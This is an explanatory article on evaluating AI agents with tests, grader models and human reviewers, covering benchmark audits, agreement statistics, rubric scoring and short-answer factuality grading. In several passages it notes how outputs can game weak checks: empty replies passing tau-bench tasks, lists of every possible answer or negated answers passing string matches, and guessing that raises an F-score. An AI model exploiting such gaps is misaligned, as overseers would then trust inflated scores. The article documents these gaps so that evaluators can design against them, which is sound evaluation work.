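# Grading AI agents' output with models: coherence, factual accuracy and instruction adherence

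## Why much of what agents produce must be judged rather than tested

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Before it answers, it can search the web, read and write files, run code or change records in a database. It may produce a report, a reply to a customer, a spreadsheet or a change to a program, and a developer comparing two versions of an agent may have thousands of these outputs to check. A short program can test some of them. For many of the rest, no such program exists, so developers ask a second language model to read and grade the output.

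Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the main terms in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A transcript is the complete record of one run, including every message, tool call and tool result (other writers call it a trace or a trajectory). The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader is anything that scores some part of the agent's work. A grader model is a grader that is itself a language model, and research papers mostly call it an LLM judge.

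Suppose a research agent must write a briefing for a board of directors on a company's quarterly results, in at most 300 words, with figures in euros, a source for every figure, and no investment advice. A program can count the words, but it can't check whether the briefing will give a director the right understanding of the quarter.

### Code, models and people as graders

Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds, and agent evaluations typically combine them. A code-based grader compares strings, runs tests, inspects a database or counts tool calls. It is fast, cheap and reproducible, and when it makes a mistake, a developer can usually see why. *GameEngineBench* (2026), for example, gives coding agents tasks in a networked game engine and grades them only with compiled tests. Regrading all 1,210 submissions reproduced every verdict. But code-based graders are brittle. They reject good answers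 that their developers did not foresee, and they miss nuance.

A grader model reads the output, usually with a rubric (a list of criteria the output should meet) and sometimes with a reference answer (a known good answer). It can handle free-form text and requirements that nobody could write as code. But its verdict can change from one run to the next, it costs more than code, and somebody has to check its verdicts against human ones before trusting it. The cost varies a lot with the task. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the grader model and a second model playing the shopper together cost about $0.59 per trial, or $94 for 160 trials. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents rebuild the experiments of machine-learning papers from scratch, and estimated that the grader model cost about $66 per submission.

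That $66 compares with the tens of hours a human expert needed to grade a single attempt. Developers still check the other two kinds of grader against human judgment, but people are slow and expensive, and specialist work needs specialist graders. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, modelled on real work products that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation then compared unlabelled deliverables, and each comparison took over an hour. Two experts reached the same verdict 71% of the time. An experimental grader model matched the experts 66% of the time, so it agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with each other.

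Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, with models where necessary, and with people sparingly, as a check on the rest. How often models are needed therefore depends on how much code can grade.

### Where tests suffice

Tests work when a program can check whether the agent succeeded. In programming, the program can run a test that failed before the agent's change and should pass after it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, takes 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and runs two sets of hidden tests on each fix, one to check that the fix works and the other to check that nothing else broke. For an agent that books flights or processes refunds, the program can check a row in a database. For a question with a numerical answer, such as a company's third-quarter revenue, it can check for an exact match.

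On such tasks, code can be both a better and a cheaper grader than a model. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, compared a hand-coded checker and a grader model with human verdicts on the same 120 completed tasks. The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model agreed on 95. Both used the same checklist, but the code did better because it read the application's state directly, while the model had to infer it from screenshots chosen from the run. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, code and a grader model agreed 99.87% of the time because the tasks left little room for interpretation. Code does nearly all the grading in that benchmark, and the model grades two subjective goals.

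A test suite can be consistent and still wrong, so building a good one takes work. *GameEngineBench* traced 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to the behaviour each one observes, confirmed that every reference solution passed (220 of 220 runs), and then ran the suites on deliberately broken copies of those solutions to see how many the tests would catch. Few benchmarks are checked this thoroughly, and the results are poor when these checks are skipped.

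### Where tests fail

Tests can misjudge agents' work even in programming, where testing should work best. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Most often the tests were too strict. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes on import. Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for features that the description left out. The auditors picked hard cases, so 59.4% can't be used as an estimate for the whole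 benchmark, but at least about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks again had tests that were too strict. Others had tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

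Tests that check too little are arguably the more worrying failure, since nobody complains about a pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. This estimate is adjusted for noise in the reviews, which was considerable. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. The agents had one attempt, without the feedback that human contributors normally get, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The result is therefore best read as a measure of what the tests miss rather than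 of what agents can do.

One response is to keep the tests and add judgement. For Cognition's coding benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote weighted criteria for design and scope as well as working code. For example, a thorough agent fixes both the bug in the request and the same bug in related code. A solution that misses a blocking criterion scores zero. The best model scored 45.5%.

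Checks on databases and strings have flaws too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents partly on requests they should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than a real agent built on GPT-4o. A check that only looks for the right words somewhere in the answer will pass an agent that lists every possible answer or puts "not" in front of the correct one.

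Tests can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a grader that failed an agent for writing 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991… In another case, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the intended solution, and failed the task as written.

All of this applies to tasks that end in a checkable result, which the board briefing hardly has. It could open with revenue or with the profit warning, and it could explain a fall in margins in a clause or a paragraph. Hundreds of different texts would serve the board equally well, so a test that accepts only one of them measures resemblance to that text. Office work is usually like this. Of the 100 everyday tasks in *ShellBench* (2026), 90 need a grader model because they ask for a note, a reply or an edited file, which string checks grade poorly.

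Developers can't always solve this problem by writing a reference answer either. Writing one for a *GDPval* task takes a professional most of a working day, and the result is only one of many good answers. Patwardhan and colleagues compared agents' work with the professional's own deliverable, and the agents' work sometimes won. A grader that used the deliverable as an answer key would have marked those wins as errors.

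Reference answers also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the questions in five popular factual question sets whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to those questions were out of date, depending on the set. One set, released in 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point. GPT-4o-mini was unfairly marked down in this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automated search that was right about 90% of the time. The problem is worse for a briefing on quarterly results, because companies restate their accounts and a figure that was right last month may be wrong now.

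The standard for judging an output also depends on its purpose. Anthropic points out that "comprehensive", "well-sourced" and even "correct" mean different things for a market scan, a due-diligence report before an acquisition, and a scientific paper. Rounding revenue to the nearest ten million euros is sensible in a 300-word briefing but unacceptable in an audit. A test can't apply the right standard unless someone specifies the purpose, and people usually do that in plain English, which a reader then has to interpret.

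Researchers tried for years to score free text without a judge. BLEU, designed for machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human-written reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Counting shared words can work for translation, where a good output tends to resemble the reference, but *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) recounts that BLEU tracked human judgement poorly on tasks such as captions and dialogue. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found BLEU sensitive to filler words and length, which can change without altering a reply's meaning. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), word-overlap scores correlated with human ratings of quality and naturalness at less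 than 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported correlations of −0.88 for one version of BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, so the systems people liked better tended to score worse.

"Operating profit rose to €38 million" and "Operating profit fell to €38 million" share five of their six words but report opposite changes. "The company earned more from its business this quarter" agrees with the first sentence but shares none of its words.

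### Four qualities of one briefing

A person or model judging the briefing needs to know what to judge it for, because "Is it good?" combines at least four questions.

- **Coherence** is whether the parts of the text follow from one another, avoid contradiction and form an ordered whole.
- **Factual accuracy** is whether its claims are true of the world, a claim being one statement that a grader can check by itself.
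- **Groundedness** is whether the sources that the agent received, retrieved or cited support those claims.
- **Instruction adherence** is whether the text meets the requirements of the user and of the operator, the business that deploys the agent.

These come apart more easily than one might expect. Suppose the agent writes the briefing four times.

The first version fails only on coherence. Every figure is right and every source is in place, but it discusses "this decline" two paragraphs before it mentions any decline, and it switches between quarterly and annual figures so that a director loses track.

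In the second version, the agent relies on a news article that misprinted the operating profit as €48 million, while the company's accounts give €38 million. The briefing repeats €48 million and cites the article. A grader that compares the claim with the cited source will rightly pass it as grounded, even though the claim is false.

The third version includes the claim that the finance director joined in March. The claim is accurate but ungrounded, because it came from the model's training and appears in nothing the agent retrieved or cited. It breaks no instruction, since the request demanded sources only for figures. A board may well still object, because its members can't verify the claim without redoing the research.

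The fourth version is clear, true and fully sourced. It is also 340 words long and closes by observing that the shares look cheap.

Code can catch the extra 40 words, and it can check that a link follows every number and that no dollar signs appear. But a reader has to judge whether "the shares look cheap" amounts to investment advice, and the same is true of almost everything that went wrong in the other three versions. The qualities overlap slightly, so a carelessly written rubric can count the same mistake twice. A figure with no source breaks an instruction, while a figure that doesn't appear in its cited source fails on groundedness.

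Experts grading for *GDPval* saw the same separation when they explained why they had preferred the human deliverable. xAI's Grok was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors, but its most common reason for losing was that it had not followed the instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly on formatting. A developer trying to improve either model could not have seen this from a single score for "quality".

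For research agents, Anthropic suggests separate checks that the sources support the claims, that all the key facts are present, and that the sources are authoritative. It also suggests having a model read the whole output for coherence and completeness.

Published studies use these labels differently. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model that writes long research documents, defines "factuality" as the degree to which a document provides valid citations that entail its claims. By the definitions above, that is groundedness, and the briefing with the misprinted €48 million would score perfectly on it. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely, for both false claims stated as fact and claims that have no support, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which of these the study counted.

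### Putting a number on agreement with people

Before relying on a grader, users need to know how often it agrees with people. The usual procedure is to collect human labels (pass or fail verdicts) on a sample of outputs, run the grader on the same sample, and compare the results. There are several ways to measure agreement, and the obvious one is misleading.

Suppose people read 100 briefings and pass 70 of them. The grader passes 63 of those 70 and fails 24 of the other 30. Another, useless grader passes all 100.

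| | Passes, of the 70 people passed | Fails, of the 30 people failed | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working grader | 63 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.85 | about 0.69 |
| Grader that passes everything | 70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the grader and the people reach the same verdict. Here it is 63 plus 24 out of 100, or 0.87. But the grader in the second row, which passes every briefing without reading any, still gets 0.70 because 70 of the 100 briefings were good. If 95 had been good, it would have got 0.95.

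Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of good outputs that the grader passes and the share of bad outputs that it fails. For the working grader, these are 63/70 = 0.90 and 24/30 = 0.80, which average to 0.85. The useless grader's rates are 1 and 0, so it scores 0.50 on any mix of good and bad work.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People pass 70% of the outputs and the working grader passes 69% (the 63, plus 6 bad ones it let through). If both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass an output 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.483 of the time and both fail it 0.30 × 0.31 = 0.093 of the time, so they would agree on 0.576 of the outputs. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible excess, which here is (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.69.

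Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *ShellBench*'s grader model matched the consensus of human annotators on 250 of 278 decisions, or 89.9%, with a kappa of 0.75. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59, and notes that such gaps occur when one verdict is much more common than the other.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should go by balanced accuracy when comparing graders. In one of their cases, two graders look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. Grader A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses; grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher raw accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because harmless responses are so common, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of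 the two rates, at 0.81 to 0.75.

Their deeper reason is that graders are mostly used to compare agents. If one agent truly succeeds on 70% of briefings and another on 50%, the working grader in the table will pass 69% of the first agent's briefings and 55% of the second's. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 14 because the grader passes 90% of good work but also 20% of bad, and it multiplies every gap by the difference between those two rates, 0.70. Unlike raw agreement, balanced accuracy rises and falls exactly with that difference.

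Kappa, unlike balanced accuracy, changes with the share of good work in the sample. If the same working grader sees 90 good briefings and 10 bad ones, and passes 81 of the good ones and fails 8 of the bad ones, its balanced accuracy is still 0.85. Its kappa drops to about 0.53, even though the grader has not got any worse. Kappas from samples with different shares of good work are therefore hard to compare, and many papers report kappa without giving the share.

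Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures the consistency of two raters, when what matters is accuracy against the truth. That is a fair point where the truth is known, but for a board briefing it mostly isn't. The human label is also a fallible judgment, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. Kappa is still useful in such cases if someone also computes it between two people who graded the same outputs. A kappa of 0.69 for a grader model is very good if two directors reach 0.70 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.95.

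## How a grader model turns an output into a score

A grader model takes a prompt and writes a reply, like any other language model. A program builds the prompt by inserting the agent's output into a template, then extracts a verdict from the reply. The developer has to decide what else goes into the prompt, what form the verdict takes, and how to combine several verdicts into one score.

### What the grader sees and what it returns

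For the board briefing, the prompt would contain the original request and the finished text. It may also contain the company's accounts, the articles the agent retrieved, a reference answer or a rubric. These additions determine what the grader can check. A grader that sees only the briefing can judge whether it is clear, but must rely on its own memory to judge whether operating profit was €38 million.

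The instruction comes next. A typical short one, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), calls for a single integer from 0 to 100 that takes into account helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. It leaves the grader to determine how much each quality counts and what separates a 70 from an 80. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is now withdrawing, recommends much longer instructions, with examples of great, fair and poor answers.

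In that service, the grader returns a number and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. The program clips the number to the permitted range and records 0 if the result isn't a number. A garbled reply can therefore give a good briefing the same score as a worthless one, so these failures are worth counting separately.

Developers can inspect the grader's written reasoning when a verdict looks wrong. It is less clear whether more reasoning improves the verdicts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) compared nine grader setups with physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on medical advice. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 with its reasoning mode off and 0.820 to 0.825 with it on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did very slightly better without reasoning. However, each verdict concerned one narrow criterion, so there may have been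 little to reason about.

### Pass, rate, compare or match

The simplest verdict is a pass or fail on one criterion, such as "The briefing gives investment advice". This suits requirements with a definite answer, and a developer can see what went wrong. Graders also tend to agree on such verdicts. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software specifications, collected nine model verdicts on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. Two verdicts on the same pair matched 94.08% of the time when graders chose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and 92.28% of the time when they also had to separate requirements that the response contradicted from those it merely failed to meet.

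A pass/fail verdict doesn't show how badly an output failed, so a briefing of 301 words fails a 300-word limit just as one of 600 does. Some developers add a half mark for borderline cases, but this creates a problem if they later want a simple pass rate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests graders on agents' tool calls, let them answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then tried converting the half marks to pass/fail by counting each one as correct. Two graders that had given half marks in more than a quarter of cases gained 12 to 13 points as a result, and the new ranking of graders had almost no correlation with the original. A developer who needs pass/fail verdicts is better off asking for them from the start.

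A numerical scale keeps the degrees. It suits qualities such as clarity, and OpenAI recommends gradual scores for training, because they help to show which changes improve an answer. The difficulty is that the numbers have no fixed meaning. To measure whether graders use them in the same way, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variance of the scores into parts:

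ICC = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(graders) + V(rest)]

V(outputs) is the variance due to differences between the outputs. V(graders) is the variance due to some graders giving consistently higher scores than others, and V(rest) is everything else, such as one grader scoring one particular output unusually low. An ICC of 1 means the graders are interchangeable, while 0 means the scores reflect nothing about the outputs.

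In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. I wouldn't treat 0 to 5 as the best scale for every task, since 0 to 10 did best on one of the six sets of tasks, but scores from different scales clearly aren't interchangeable. Some graders average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which produces finer scores.

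Graders can also agree with one another on a score that differs from the one people gave. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested graders on seven collections of work that people had rated on an ordered scale. In all seven, the graders agreed with one another more than with the people. On essays by language learners, three fast commercial models matched the human rating only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas individual human raters matched their colleagues' average rating 51% of the time. The models mostly gave lower scores than people did, possibly because the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

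A grader asked which of two briefings is better doesn't have to decide what a 7 means. Comparison suits a developer choosing between two versions of an agent, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of graders on students' mathematics, notes that it is central to collecting preferences. Its drawback is that the grader picks a winner even when both briefings are bad or equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair, and for one pair the figure reached 56%. When the same models scored each answer separately out of 10, the average gaps between the paired answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, which were not statistically significant overall. The models are old and the pairs were deliberately hard. Yagubyan also shuffled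 the order of the answers, so some of the inconsistency may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

The remaining option is to show the grader a reference answer and ask whether the output matches it. This works well for exam questions and single facts, but an incomplete instruction can lead to wrong scores. A sample prompt in OpenAI's documentation tells the grader to give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the two are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise. A grader could reasonably give 0.5 to "operating profit fell to €38 million" when the reference answer is that it rose. The reference answer may also be out of date or too narrow.

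### Writing the criteria

A rubric breaks one large question into several small ones. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes instructions for a model that writes rubrics, which would work equally well for a person. Each criterion should test one thing, make sense by itself and have a yes-or-no answer. It should also be specific to the task and hard to satisfy with padding or stock phrases.

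The criterion "The briefing is accurate and well sourced" breaks most of these rules. It tests two things, and a grader without the accounts can't tell what would count as accurate. "States that operating profit was €38 million" is much better because it includes the fact the grader needs.

Criteria in a rubric often overlap, especially when a model writes the rubric. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) randomly removed a few criteria from model-written rubrics and retrained a grader on the rest. The grader's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points, which suggests that much of the rubrics' content was redundant. Redundancy distorts a weighted score because an agent gains or loses points twice for the same thing.

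Rubric writers can handle faults in two ways. They can word each criterion so that meeting it is always good, as in "The response does not give investment advice", or they can describe the fault itself and attach negative points. Both work, but it is easy to get the sign wrong. While adapting a medical benchmark for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. They also found a pair in which one criterion awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and the other deducted 10 for the same advice.

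Anthropic recommends using a separate grader for each dimension of quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make something up. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) similarly let graders of image-and-text tasks answer "N/A" when the material was unclear or impossible to assess. On one group of tests, two of the models did so in nearly half of the cases. Where models failed to abstain, their scores were as unreliable as before. An "Unknown" option can therefore prevent some bad verdicts, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are reliable.

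### Scoring the briefing

Once the grader has a verdict on each criterion, ordinary code can do the arithmetic. Some rubrics use weights that are never negative and add up to 1, as in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), so the score is the total weight of the criteria met. Where there are penalties, the usual formula is:

score = points from all criteria met, including negative points / sum of the positive points available

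Here is a possible rubric for the briefing, supposing that the company blamed its lower margins on freight costs.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that operating profit was €38 million | +10 |
| Reports the profit warning | +8 |
| Attributes the fall in margins to higher freight costs | +5 |
| Gives a source for every figure | +5 |
| Contains at most 300 words | +2 |
| Mixes quarterly and annual figures without labelling them | −6 |
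| Gives investment advice | −9 |

The positive points add up to 30. The scores below assume that each of the four flawed briefings from the previous section has only its one flaw.

| Briefing | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muddles quarterly and annual figures | 30 − 6 = 24 | 0.80 |
| Gives operating profit as €48 million | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0.67 |
| Adds an unsourced remark about the finance director | 30 | 1.00 |
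| Runs to 340 words and says the shares look cheap | 30 − 2 − 9 = 19 | 0.63 |

Two of these results look wrong to me. The briefing with the unsourced remark gets full marks because no criterion covers it, and a rubric can't penalise a fault that its author didn't foresee. The briefing that misleads the board about profit also scores higher than the one with a stray comment on the share price. Adding a criterion worth −10 for any figure that contradicts the accounts would deliberately count the error twice, cutting the misleading briefing's score to 10/30, or 0.33.

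No choice of weights will suit every reader, and a weighted average always allows strengths to make up for a serious fault. Anthropic describes alternatives in which an output must pass every grader, or must pass some while the others contribute to a score. The blocking criteria in Cognition's coding benchmark work this way.

The program also needs a rule for scoring "unknown" verdicts. Suppose it drops the footnotes when it extracts the text of a briefing that meets every other criterion, so the grader can't assess the criterion on sources. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, skips such a criterion by default and removes its points from the denominator. The briefing then scores 25/25, or 1.00. If the program counted the criterion as failed, the score would be 25/30, or 0.83. Skipping is fairer to the agent, but it can produce a perfect score from very little evidence,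 so developers should report how often criteria are skipped.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this method on a large scale to chatbots' medical advice. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion has positive or negative points and belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

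The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the chatbot's reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. A program then applies the formula above to each conversation, averages the results, and limits the average to the range from 0 to 1.

OpenAI checked this grader on 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with the physicians using macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians shared and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader found. This mean stays low if either share is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for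 "met" and "not met".

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the combinations. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each physician against the others on the same data and got 0.672, while Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 0.698. On this measure, a grader model agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

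This is good evidence for the 34 shared criteria, but they make up a small part of the benchmark, and OpenAI's check includes none of the criteria that were each written for a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were of that kind.

The Japanese adaptation fills some of this gap. Hisada and colleagues had physicians grade replies on 997 case-specific criteria and then settle their disagreements. All nine grader setups agreed with the settled verdicts more (0.795 to 0.851) than two physicians had agreed with each other before settling their disagreements (0.756 on a similar measure). This doesn't show that the models grade better than physicians, because a settled verdict is easier to match than one colleague's first opinion.

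Changing the grader can also change the scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to grade the model gpt-oss-120b, and the score on the shared criteria was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as grader. The paper therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

OpenAI has since published a successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). It uses conversations that physicians wrote with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, covering care consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. This seems a sensible way to avoid the contradictions that can arise when several physicians contribute criteria and nobody reconciles them.

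### What an official answer contributes

HealthBench doesn't show how much of a grader's success comes from the model and how much from the rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) tested this with 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, covering eight subjects from mathematics to Chinese. The questions called for short answers, essays and drawings, and the models described the drawings in words.

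GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort, for a total of six model setups. Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank sheet. The same six setups then each graded all eight sheets three times, producing 8 × 24 × 6 × 3 = 3,456 verdicts. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks on the 16 questions that had them.

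For model-written answers, 95.6% of the variance in scores came from which answer was being graded and 0.2% from which judge graded it. The remaining 4.3% came from judges treating particular answers differently. Luna's answers scored 0.143 higher when Luna wrote them with higher reasoning effort, but raising a judge's reasoning effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Six setups of larger, more expensive models gave much the same scores as the cheap ones.

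Lin then took away parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the same judges grade the same answers again.

| What the judges received | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well sharply reduced agreement and made the judges more generous by 0.074 of full marks. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because the judges now had to work out the answer themselves. They could do this on a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, where their marks still separated strong answers from weak ones. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread of marks fell to about a third of what it had been.

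I find this convincing for exams with answer keys, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. No human marked these answers, so the experiment measures whether judges agree with one another, and they could share the same mistakes. There were only twelve questions, and only five separated the writers well enough for Lin to measure how the spread changed. All the questions were from Taiwan, and the grading was in Traditional Chinese. The cheap judges were also fairly capable models, so a much smaller one might do worse.

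The method helped little with the essays, which are the closest thing in the experiment to a board briefing. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish between them.

The six questions whose sources published no rubric, mostly free writing, had an ICC of only 0.466. The judges disagreed about as much as usual in absolute terms, but they gave every answer nearly the same mark. This made V(outputs) small, which lowers the ICC even when the judges are no noisier.

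Li and colleagues offer some evidence that graders miss real differences in open-ended work. For summary quality, the ICC was 0.930 for their human panel but only 0.573 for their panel of models. The human panel was twice as large, which would raise its ICC somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. The models were older than Lin's, so newer ones may do better.

Work like the briefing has no official answer, but an expert can write parts of an answer into the criteria. Those parts have to be right. Hisada and colleagues graded 54 Japanese replies to a user with chest pain, first with a directly translated rubric that required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the replies met that criterion. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 did.

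## Checking factual claims against the open record

When an expert writes "operating profit was €38 million" into a rubric, the grader only has to compare two figures. Most of the briefing's claims will not be in any rubric, so the grader has to look them up in a public record such as Wikipedia or the web. The methods for doing this developed from the simpler task of grading a short answer to a single factual question.

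### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

OpenAI's SimpleQA set the pattern for short answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe its 4,326 questions, each of which has one indisputable answer that shouldn't change over time. Two people answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if they agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. A grader model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

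- **Correct**: the reply contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect**: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted**: the reply doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either. "I don't know" is the obvious case.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. In another check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 were right. Those 15 errors affected only 1.5% of the answers but made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" verdicts. As answers improve, the grader's mistakes will make up a larger share of the "incorrect" verdicts that remain.

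In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and rewrote the grader's instructions. To find weak points in the old instructions, they had the grader mark each reply ten times with highly random sampling, then read the replies whose grades varied most.

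The old grading instructions handled numbers and hedged answers poorly. They required numbers to match to the last significant figure, so a reply of 8,333 United Nations volunteers failed against a reference answer of 8,282. The reference answer now includes a range, here 8,199 to 8,365, though small counts must still match exactly. A reply that lists several candidates must now settle on one, or it counts as not attempted, so that a model can't earn points by naming every plausible answer.

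Abstentions need their own count because plain accuracy scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, even though a wrong answer does more harm. The results for two older models that Haas and colleagues tested show how much this can matter.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| Incorrect | 16.3% | 62.6% |
| Not attempted | 64.5% | 3.0% |
| Correct, of those attempted | 54.1% | 35.5% |
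| F-score | 28.3 | 34.9 |

GPT-4o got more questions right, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The F-score tries to balance these by taking the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. For C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

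The formula still rewards guessing. If a model attempts one more question with probability p of being right, it adds on average 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the guess raises the score whenever p is greater than F/2. For GPT-4o, that threshold is about 17%.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score has a loophole of this kind, and suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for no attempt, and subtracts a penalty for a wrong answer. Any penalty larger than about a third of a point would put Claude Opus 4 ahead of GPT-4o. With a penalty of 9 points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right. The penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but to set it the developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than none. The penalty should probably be high for figures that go to a board.

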